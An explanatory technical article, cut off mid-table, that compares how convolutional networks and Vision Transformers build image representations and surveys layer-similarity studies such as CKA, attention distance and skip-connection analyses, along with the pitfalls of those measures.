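# Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks: How Their Visual Representations Differ, and Whether Sparse Autoencoder Findings Carry Over

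## How convolutional networks and Vision Transformers turn an image into features

Convolutional networks (CNNs) and Vision Transformers (ViTs) are the two main families of neural networks for images. Both turn a grid of pixels into features, lists of numbers that a simple last layer can use to identify what the image shows, but they combine information across the image in different ways. Do they learn the same things about images? Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split another network's activity into separate components to help explain it. If a method like this explains the inside of one family, does it also explain the other?

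We can follow one photograph through a standard model of each kind. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

### The photograph in ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer CNN that researchers still use as a reference model. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 learned weights. The network places a filter over one spot in the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels resemble the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain slant. The network then moves the filter two pixels along (a stride of 2) and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole photograph. This operation, called convolution, produces a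 feature map for each filter, a grid of 112 × 112 numbers that records where the pattern occurred and how strongly.

Next, max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighborhood and halves the grid's height and width again. The four stages that follow contain 16 blocks in total. Each block mixes the channels (the maps of the different filters) at each position with 1 × 1 filters, gathers information from neighboring positions with 3 × 3 filters, and then mixes the channels again. The grid's height and width halve from one stage to the next, and the number of channels doubles.

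| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Receptive field, in pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| Stage 1 (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 |
| Stage 2 (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 512 | just under 100 |
| Stage 3 (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | wider than the photograph |
| Stage 4 (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | wider than the photograph |

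A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it. The last column gives its maximum size, calculated from the filter sizes and strides. The filters stay small, but after the grid's resolution has been halved a few times, one step on the grid equals 8 or 16 pixels of the photograph, so a 3 × 3 filter covers much more of it. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how much each pixel actually influences a unit (the effective receptive field) and found that in ResNets this influence is highly local and spreads only gradually with depth.

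At the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 final maps over its 49 positions. This step, called average pooling, removes the grid and leaves a list of 2,048 numbers. A last layer turns the list into scores for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs the network was trained on.

### The same photograph in ViT-B/16

The transformer was designed for text and takes in a sequence of vectors, one per word or piece of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies it to images with as few changes as possible, by cutting each image into square patches and treating the patches as words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the 224 × 224 photograph gives 224 × 224 / 256 = 196 patches, in a 14 × 14 grid.

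Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps them to a vector of length $D$ = 768, called the patch token. The two lengths match only by coincidence at this model size. Self-attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, ignores their order, so the network adds a position embedding to each token. This is a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. The network also puts a CLS token, an extra vector that corresponds to no patch, at the front. The photograph is now 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, and it keeps that shape through all twelve layers.

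Every layer does two things to these vectors:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Here $z$ is the table of 197 tokens, one per row, and LN (layer normalization) rescales each row. MSA is multi-head self-attention, twelve copies of the following calculation side by side:

$$\mathrm{SA}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V$$

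Multiplying each token by three learned matrices gives it a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$), each of length $D_h$ = 64. The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the first token's query and the second's key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, here 8, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens, near or far. The layer has twelve copies of this computation, called heads, each with its own matrices and so its own attention weights. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs into a vector of length 768 for each token.

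One attention head in one layer computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, and it computes new ones for every image. A CNN, by contrast, learns during training how to combine neighboring positions, and that mapping then stays fixed while it processes images (*VisionHOPE*, 2026).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks them back to 768. After the twelfth layer, a classifier takes only the CLS token as input, so information from the patches can affect the classification only if attention has moved it into that token.

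Both formulas end by adding the input back in, so each layer adds to the tokens rather than replacing them. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. ResNet-50's blocks also add their input back, computing $y = F(x) + x$, and the "Res" in its name comes from this shortcut. But each block then sets negative values in the sum to zero, and each new stage changes the grid and the number of channels, so the network has to convert the old sum to a new shape. As a result, vectors have the same length throughout a ViT but four different lengths at the ends of ResNet-50's stages, which matters when comparing early and late layers or training one sparse autoencoder per layer.

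### What convolution builds in and a ViT has to learn

Convolution builds assumptions about images into a network before any training. One is locality. A 3 × 3 filter combines only neighboring positions, so the network can combine distant parts of an image only in later layers. Another is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, since the same filter runs over every position. If a cat moves to the right in the image, the features it produces move to the right in the feature maps. This property, called translation equivariance, is only approximate when the stride is larger than one pixel.

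A ViT has much less image-specific structure built in than a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only its MLPs are local and translation-equivariant, while attention spans the whole image from the first layer on. Before training, the position embeddings contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout of images from data. Trained ViTs do learn this layout, since nearby patches end up with similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. A ViT also has to learn from data to combine nearby patches in its early layers. Raghu and colleagues found that their larger ViTs did not learn to do this when trained only on ImageNet, and these models also performed much worse.

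How much data a ViT needs to match a CNN depends partly on how it is trained. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on subsets of JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labeled images. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 of about the same speed when trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The researchers concluded that the assumptions in convolution help when data are scarce, but that a network can do without them if it has enough data. Better training recipes, particularly the DeiT series, later brought plain ViTs level with good CNNs on ImageNet alone, without hundreds of millions of images.

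### Small details and the patch grid

ResNet-50 also reaches a 14 × 14 grid in its third stage, but only after 22 convolutional layers have processed the image, most of them on finer grids. ViT-B/16 produces a 14 × 14 grid in its first step and never uses a finer one.

Suppose the photograph shows a bird whose eye is six pixels wide. The eye shares a token with the feathers around it. If it lies on the border between patches, it is split across two or even four tokens, and attention has to combine them. Projecting a patch to a token need not lose any pixel information. In ViT-B/16, the projection turns the 768 numbers in a patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and a matrix of that shape can preserve everything. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of a trained projection look like building blocks for fine structure within a patch. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the projection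 has to compress 3,072 numbers into 768.

Smaller patches give a finer grid but require more computation. Halving the side of each patch gives four times as many patches and about sixteen times as many attention weights. The grid also limits how precisely an investigator can locate a feature, because a map of where the feature is active in ViT-B/16 has 196 cells, each the size of a patch.

### Designs that blur the line

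The Swin Transformer shares several design features with CNNs. It starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels, computes attention only within local windows, shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders, and reduces the grid of patches in stages.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) changed ResNet-50 step by step toward Swin, without adding attention, and reported ImageNet accuracy at each step. The first step changed only the training, using 300 passes through the data instead of the 90 used for ResNets, a newer optimizer, and heavier distortion and mixing of the training images. This raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Changing the distribution of blocks over the stages gave 79.4%, and a first layer that cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches gave 79.5%. Filters that each work on a single channel, combined with wider layers, gave 80.5%. These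 filters resemble attention in that both mix information across positions and leave the mixing of channels to other layers. Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 filters added 0.7 points, which only recovered the accuracy just lost by rearranging the block, and still larger filters gave no further gain. With fewer activation functions and normalization layers, the network reached 81.4% and passed the Swin model that uses similar compute. The resulting family of networks is called ConvNeXt.

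Of those 5.3 points, 2.7 came from the training recipe. Half of the improvement, in other words, had nothing to do with architecture.

### Training objectives

A network's training task is chosen separately from its architecture. In supervised training, the network learns to predict the label that a person gave each image. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that the vector for an image lies close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions.

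DINOv2 uses neither labels nor captions. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different views of the same image, and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. In masked reconstruction, a network fills in the missing parts of an image, either as pixels or as learned features. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the report on DINOv2's successor, links the popularity of masked reconstruction to ViTs, since an image already divided into patches is easy to mask.

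Most of these objectives work with either family. OpenAI's CLIP came in ResNet and ViT versions, and *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) includes versions of the original DINO with each kind of backbone (the main network that supplies features to other systems).

### Why a plain comparison misleads

An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT differ in architecture, but also in training images, objective, augmentation (the distortions applied to the images during training) and usually size. If they respond differently to a test, the test alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible. Even careful studies have to work with existing models. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compares six CNNs and two ViTs with recordings of brain activity. Four of the CNNs learned from ImageNet labels and neither of the ViTs did, so the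 two CLIP models are the only pair with the same objective and different architectures.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, object to the usual comparison of ResNet with ViT because ViTs tend to have better training recipes and newer components. They instead compare ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B/16, which have 89 and 87 million parameters. The supervised versions both score 85.5% on ImageNet, and the CLIP versions, trained on the same 400 million image-caption pairs, score 66.3% and 67.0%. The two models are about as closely matched as ready-made models can be, though they still differ in details of their training.

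Matching how the networks were trained can change which architecture scores higher. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) fitted a linear formula to the features of networks that received no further training, to predict how bent the fingers in a photograph are. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the formula accounts for. When a ConvNeXt and a ViT had both trained on ImageNet-1K labels, the ConvNeXt scored slightly higher, 0.405 to 0.379. Without that matching, the CLIP ViT scored 0.551 and a large ConvNeXt 0.455. More training data for the ConvNeXt had a larger effect (0.05) than the choice of architecture (0.026).

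Shkolnikov credits the remaining gap, up to about 0.55 for the best ViTs, to the training objective, which slightly overstates the evidence. Those ViTs also trained on far more images than ImageNet-1K contains, and the comparison included no CNN trained with a CLIP or DINO objective, so the effects of objective and data can't be separated. The matched pair also differ in size, at 198 million and 304 million parameters. But the finding relevant here, that the ViT's apparent advantage disappears once the pretraining matches, does not depend on what explains the remaining gap.

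Siméoni and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training. They trained ConvNeXts to imitate their largest DINOv3 model and compared them with the original supervised ConvNeXts. On ImageNet with cleaned-up labels, the smallest supervised ConvNeXt scored 87.3% at 256 pixels and its DINOv3 counterpart scored 86.6%, but at 512 pixels the supervised model scored 83.0% and the DINOv3 one 87.7%. On ADE20k, a test of labeling every pixel in a scene, the supervised model scored 24.8 and the DINOv3 one 42.7. So two networks with the same layers can perform very differently, and which one scores higher can depend on the image resolution used in the test.

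Restricting the training data sometimes makes a difference between the families disappear. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1K, CNNs averaged 32.5% correct and ViTs 31.2%, no significant difference. (On a second measure, the benefit from fragments that line up with the contour, the p-value was 0.016. The study used a threshold of 0.01; at the more common 0.05 it would have reported a difference.)

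### Where the two families stand

The ViT is now the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models, and CNNs remain competitive at moderate size. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, note that recent vision-language systems such as SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL still use essentially the ViT of 2020. Among models with roughly 88 million parameters trained only on ImageNet, they list accuracies of 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B, 83.8% for the older ViT recipe DeiT-III and 84.2% for their own modernized ViT. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) likewise concludes from the literature that large filters and modern training helped CNNs close much of the gap with transformers, but adds that most comparisons use ImageNet classification and only occasionally test detection or segmentation. This limits the comparisons, because the two families can perform equally well on classification and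 still differ on segmentation. The DINOv3 students of Siméoni and colleagues, which learned from the same ViT teacher, are practically equal on ImageNet with cleaned-up labels, at 89.3% for ViT-B and 89.2% for ConvNeXt-B, yet on ADE20k segmentation the ViT scores 51.8 and the ConvNeXt 46.3. The ViT also uses 216 billion operations on a 512-pixel image, compared with 81 billion for the ConvNeXt.

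## Comparing the layers: similarity scores, attention distance and skip connections

Two networks can be equally accurate even if their layers represent images differently. Comparing the layers directly is difficult because their units don't match up. The first stage of ResNet-50 has 256 channels, while a token in ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers, and no channel in one corresponds to a particular number in the other. Researchers usually compare how similar each layer's activations are across a set of images instead. If both layers give a spaniel and a terrier similar activations, and a truck very different ones, they represent the similarities among those three images in the same way, whatever their individual units respond to.

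### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns this idea into a score from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. Suppose $X$ is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of $n$ images, and $Y$ is the same for another layer. The two tables need the same images in the same order, but they can differ in width. Then

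$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two images' activations in the first layer, which is large when the layer represents the two images similarly. $L$ is defined the same way for the second layer. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the averages, so an offset common to all images has no effect. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, then multiplies the two centered matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator rescales the result so that a layer compared with itself scores 1.

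Take four photographs: a white dog, a black dog, a white car and a black car. Layer A has two units. One is +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, the other +1 for white and −1 for black. Layer B has a single unit, +1 for dogs and −1 for cars. With the photographs in that order,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

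Every unit already averages zero, so centering changes nothing. Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives 16. The same calculation gives 32 for $K$ with itself and 16 for $L$ with itself. The factor $(n-1)^2$ cancels, so the CKA is $16/\sqrt{32 \times 16} \approx 0.71$.

If we add a layer C with one unit, +1 for white and −1 for black, it also scores 0.71 against A, but B and C score 0 against each other. So a score of 0.71 doesn't show whether two layers share information about dogs or about color. We can also replace A's two units with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. One new unit is positive for the white dog, negative for the black car and zero for the others, and neither unit stands for "dog" or "white" any more. All the dot products stay the same, so the new layer scores exactly 1 against the old one. *Feature Evolution and Migration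 during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that CKA does not show whether two layers contain the same features. Matching individual features takes other methods, such as sparse autoencoders.

CKA is designed to be unaffected by rotations and changes of overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't give meaningful similarities once a layer has more units than there are images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that CKA also passed a basic check that several older measures failed, detecting the similarity between corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

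### Stages in ResNets, uniformity in ViTs

The founding comparison of the two families is the 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues. They compared two CNNs (ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 of double width) with four ViTs (B/32, B/16, L/16 and H/14), using versions trained on JFT for most tests. Both families had learned from labels on the same images, so the training data and objective can't explain the differences between them, though size and the way each network produces its final answer could.

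The researchers recorded activations inside the blocks and at their outputs, including at normalization layers and the hidden units of the MLPs, so a fifty-layer ResNet contributes many more than fifty "layers" to the comparison. They computed each score from 10,240 images in batches of 1,024 and averaged it over 20 repetitions.

The first comparison covers every pair of layers within a network. In the ResNets, the similarity scores divide the layers into clear stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The ViTs are much more uniform, and their early layers resemble their late ones.

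The researchers found that roughly the lower half of the ResNet's layers matches the lowest quarter of the ViT's. About 60 recorded layers of ResNet-50 correspond to about 25 of ViT-B/32, and for the largest pair of networks, about 100 ResNet layers correspond to about 30 ViT layers. The upper half of the ResNet resembles roughly the next third of the ViT. The ViT's last third is less similar to anything in the ResNet. The researchers attribute this to those layers mainly working on the CLS token. That is plausible, since a ResNet has no such token, and repeating the comparison with a ViT that also lacks one would test it.

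Even when a ViT's early and late layers are similar, the layers between them may still change the representation. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that a high CKA shows that two layers preserve similar geometry but does not establish that one copies the other. Raghu and colleagues looked for the causes of this similarity in how far ViT attention reaches and how much passes through the skip connections.

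### How far attention reaches

For one head and one image, the mean attention distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions in pixels. Raghu and colleagues averaged this over 5,000 images. As a yardstick, a head that spread its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image would have a distance of about 117 pixels.

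In the lowest layers of the JFT-trained ViTs, some heads attend over short distances and others over long ones, whereas an early convolutional layer can only combine information from nearby pixels. In the highest ViT layers, all the heads attend globally.

Heads with very different attention patterns can have the same average attention distance. A head that puts three quarters of its weight on a patch 16 pixels away and one quarter on a patch 160 pixels away has an average distance of 52 pixels, the same as a head that attends only to patches 52 pixels away. Attention weights also show where a head gathers information from, but not what that information is or whether later layers use it.

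Raghu and colleagues also took subsets of the heads in the first block, from the most local to the most global, and calculated the CKA between each subset's output and the low layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so the global heads compute different features from the early convolutional layers. The researchers call this an interventional test, but choosing which heads to include leaves the network itself unchanged. An actual intervention would restrict what the heads can attend to, as the attention masking in some shape tests does.

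They used effective receptive fields as a measure that applies to both families. They took the activation at the center of a layer's grid, calculated its gradient with respect to every input pixel, and averaged the gradient's absolute value over channels and 32 images. A large value means that a slight change in that pixel would noticeably change the activation. Low ViT layers have larger effective receptive fields than low ResNet layers. The ViT's receptive fields become much more global about halfway through the network, while the ResNet's grow gradually.

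Even so, each ViT token stays strongly dependent on its own patch. That dependence comes mostly from the skip connections: in later attention layers it is far weaker if one measures before the layer adds its input back in. In the ResNet the choice makes little difference. The attention heads gather information from the whole image, in other words, but they add it to a token that still mostly describes its own patch. (Gradients describe only the effect of very small changes, and 32 images is a small sample, though the contrast between the two families is large.)

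### Local attention and the amount of data

Two larger ViTs, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, did not learn local attention when trained on ImageNet alone. They also performed badly, so Raghu and colleagues suggested that using local information early is important for good performance.

In an appendix to the same study, ViT-B/32, the smallest of the models, did learn local attention from ImageNet alone, and it performed about as well as the version pretrained on JFT. The failure to learn local attention from ImageNet is therefore specific to large models trained with that recipe. Local attention and accuracy go together across the three models, but this can't show that one causes the other, since a model that trains badly may fail at both.

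The amount of training data affects high layers more than low ones. The researchers trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on fractions of JFT and compared each block with the same block of a model trained on the full dataset. With 3% of the images, the low layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on all the data. The high layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger model.

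They also measured how useful each layer is with linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. They trained each probe to recognize the ImageNet categories from ten images per category. For the two largest ViTs, pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet raised the probes' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, even in middle layers. Probes on the middle layers of the larger JFT-trained ViTs were also more accurate than those on the middle layers of the JFT-trained ResNets. These results add to the CKA comparison because a layer can differ from its fully trained counterpart and still be just as useful.

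### What passes through the skip connections

Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio $\lVert z\rVert / \lVert f(z)\rVert$ for each token, where $z$ arrives through the skip connection and $f(z)$ is what the attention or the MLP adds to it. A ratio of 10 means the layer adds a vector one tenth as long as $z$.

The ratios were higher in a ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet throughout, so each ViT layer changes its input less. They also depended on the token. In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token passes through almost unchanged while the patch tokens receive large updates. This reverses in the second half, where the CLS token changes rapidly, mostly through the MLPs, and the patch tokens change little. The angles between the vectors showed the same switch, which matters because the length of an update is only a rough guide to its importance. A short vector can decide the classification if it points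 in a direction that the last layer uses.

The strongest evidence that skip connections produce the uniform similarity between layers comes from an experiment in which Raghu and colleagues trained several ViTs, each without the skip connections of one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Accuracy fell by only 4% when the block was in the middle of the network, so a ViT can lose the uniformity and keep most of its performance.

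Removing one block's skip connections does much less damage than removing all of them. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) report in *Always Skip Attention* that self-attention "catastrophically fails to train" without a skip connection, whereas CNNs and the other parts of a ViT still work reasonably well without theirs. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) gives a theoretical reason. Attention averages tokens, and repeated averaging makes them more and more alike. In a network of attention layers alone, the token matrix converges doubly exponentially with depth to rank one, where every token is a multiple of the same vector. Skip connections prevent this by leaving a path on which the original tokens bypass every layer.

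Small experiments agree with the theory. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) covers 48 training runs of ViTs, with and without skip connections, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. In nine-layer networks without skip connections, the effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions that the activations occupy) fell from 39.7 in the first block to 11.3 in the layer where it was lowest. Two of the eight runs collapsed to about rank one and classified images no better than chance.

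*Cutting the Skip* (2026) traces the difficulty of training ViTs without skip connections to poor conditioning, which makes training unstable, and proposes a way to set the initial weights so that a standard ViT trains stably without them. The resulting networks learned a richer hierarchy of layers and outperformed ordinary ViTs on dense prediction tasks, which require an output at every position in the image. The uniform layers that Raghu and colleagues observed are therefore a feature of ViTs with skip connections, and attention can work well without these connections.

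Attention may not be necessary for the pattern either. MLP-Mixer also divides images into patches and has skip connections, but it mixes information between patches with MLPs instead of attention. In a preliminary comparison, Raghu and colleagues found that its layers fall into two blocks but that overall it resembles a ViT more than a ResNet. Some of the contrast between the families probably comes from the skip connections and the constant grid of patches.

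### Location in the last layers

To test whether a token near the end of the network still describes its own part of the image, Raghu and colleagues calculated the CKA between a single token in the last block and the input patch at each position. For ResNets, they treated all the channels at one grid position as a token. In ViTs, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge. ResNet tokens were similar to patches over a wide area, though they were somewhat better localized before the final layer.

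This difference is partly due to how the networks classify, not just to their architectures. A ViT that classifies from a CLS token doesn't need its patch tokens to describe the whole image, whereas average pooling encourages every position in a ResNet to carry information about the image's category. A ViT trained without a CLS token, which averages its patch tokens as a ResNet does, had significantly less localized tokens.

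Linear probes on individual tokens gave a matching result. In the last layers of the averaging ViT and ResNet-50, a probe could classify the image well from one token, and in the averaging ViT's last layer one token was about as good as all of them together. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the ViT with a CLS token. The two ViTs were almost equally accurate when each probe used the output its network had trained with, so the choice between averaging and a CLS token affects where the information is stored more than how much there is.

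Patch tokens from a CLS-trained ViT and positions from a ResNet's last stage differ in how local they are, but changing the ViT's final step removes much of that difference. This is easy to overlook when comparing features from the two families.

### How much weight the similarity scores can bear

The layer comparisons, the comparison of heads, the localization maps and the tests with less data all rely on CKA, which has well-documented faults. The attention distances, gradients, norm ratios and probes do not use CKA, so those faults do not affect them.

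Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one group of images moves away from the rest. Take a layer's activations and a copy of them, and in the copy push the two groups apart by a distance $c$. As $c$ grows, the score between the copy and the original approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}}$$

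Here $\rho$ is the share of images in the smaller group $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's average activation, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length over all images, and $\dim_{PR}$ is an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively occupy. In the example with dogs and cars, moving only the black car far away lowers the score from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{2} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.47$. With 10,000 images, the first factor is about 1/10,000, so a single outlier can bring the score close to zero.

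The same thing happens in a trained network. Davari and colleagues took a CNN's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved a group of them in a direction that crossed no boundary between categories. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped to almost 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. CKA can also overstate similarity. It was high between the early layers of a properly trained network and those of both an untrained network and one that had memorized random labels, even though the filters looked completely different.

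Davari and colleagues then trained networks to produce similarity maps of their choice while keeping the outputs the same. A CNN with an accuracy of 85.9% still scored between 85.3% and 85.7% when they reshaped its map into a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword. In another run they made all layers similar to one another, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Reshaping the maps of ViTs gave similar results. These experiments show that networks with uniform maps can behave quite differently, and that a network with a staged map can behave the same as one with a uniform map. They don't show that the maps of Raghu and colleagues are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular map. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit the measure, and advise using several measures together.

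A few images can also produce a pattern without anyone planning it. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied ResNets in which long runs of layers are almost identical according to CKA. They used the fact that CKA can be written in terms of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most:

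$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each $u$ is a component and each $\lambda$ is the variance it explains. If one component explains nearly all the variance, CKA only measures whether the two layers have the same top component. In these ResNets, that component came from a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a network that differed only in its starting weights. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the strongest effect, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

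Such blocks arise in networks that are large relative to their training set, so the models trained on JFT's hundreds of millions of images are less likely to have them. Recomputing the ResNet and ViT maps without their dominant images would test this and take little compute.

More recently, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated layers score above zero on the standard formula. For layers of $d$ independent units with equal variance, the expected score on $n$ images is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 768 units, that is about 0.43 for 1,000 images and 0.07 for 10,000. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers adds a second bias, since deeper networks offer more chances for a high score.

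Their remedy is to shuffle the images in one of the two tables many times, recompute the score each time and count only how far the real score exceeds the typical shuffled score. If a study reports the highest score among many pairs, it has to compare that with the highest score among the shuffled pairs. They used this method to test the claim that larger vision and language models are converging on the same representation. The convergence measured by CKA and similar scores largely disappeared, but agreement about which images are each other's nearest neighbors remained.

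Units in real layers are correlated, so the number of units overstates the problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the baseline to the effective number of dimensions instead. Reducing every model in a family of language models to 128 principal components barely changed one trend in CKA, which suggests that width did not cause it.

Neither bias affects the 2021 comparison much, because Raghu and colleagues used an approximation of an unbiased HSIC estimator, which is meant to remove the baseline, and showed all pairs of layers instead of picking the best.

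### Blocks of layers in newer ViTs

Later work suggests that ViT layers are less uniform than they first appeared. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of ViTs of various sizes and training objectives by measuring the cosine similarity between a token in one layer and the same token in another. This is possible because a ViT's tokens have the same length throughout. Every model showed a few contiguous blocks of similar layers, with lower similarity between blocks. That is closer to the stages of a ResNet than the 2021 maps would suggest, although the measure is different, so comparing the scores directly would be misleading.

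Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether similar layers do similar work, which a similarity score can't establish. They trained a substitute for DINOv2 to reproduce the original's activations at every layer using only two distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. A linear probe on the substitute reached 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, or 98% with three blocks. Swapping layers in the original network preserved accuracy within a block but destroyed it between blocks. So for this model, the blocks on the map correspond to real divisions in what the layers compute.

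Training also affects the similarity map. In small ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, Jacobs and colleagues varied stochastic depth, a technique that randomly skips layers during training. The more often the network skipped layers, the more alike its layers became. Some of the similarity that appears to come from the architecture can therefore come from the training recipe. The CLS token changes direction sharply in late layers, while the patch tokens settle toward a common direction, which repeats one of the 2021 findings.

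### Architecture or training objective?

Raghu and colleagues kept the objective constant, so they could not compare the effect of architecture with that of the objective. Two later studies varied both.

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the CKA between every pair of models, using one late layer from each, and checked whether pairs that were similar on one dataset were also similar on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76, but it depended on how the models had been trained. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least. Consistency did not differ significantly between CNNs and ViTs, though it was slightly lower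 for pairs with one of each.

The title is accurate but easy to overinterpret. The study mainly measures how stable the similarities between models are from one dataset to another, not how similar the models are. It addresses how similar they are with a visual grouping, in which the models cluster clearly by training objective but not by architecture. The models' objectives are also closely tied to their training data. For instance, only image-text models had trained on the very largest datasets, and none of those models had trained on ImageNet.

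*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) removed that overlap by using 35 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. It sorted the models into families by architecture and type of training, and tested how well different similarity measures tell the families apart. Its main statistic, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

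| Measure | What it compares | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Dissimilarities between pairs of images | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between pairs of images | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Individual units, in any order | 3.59 |
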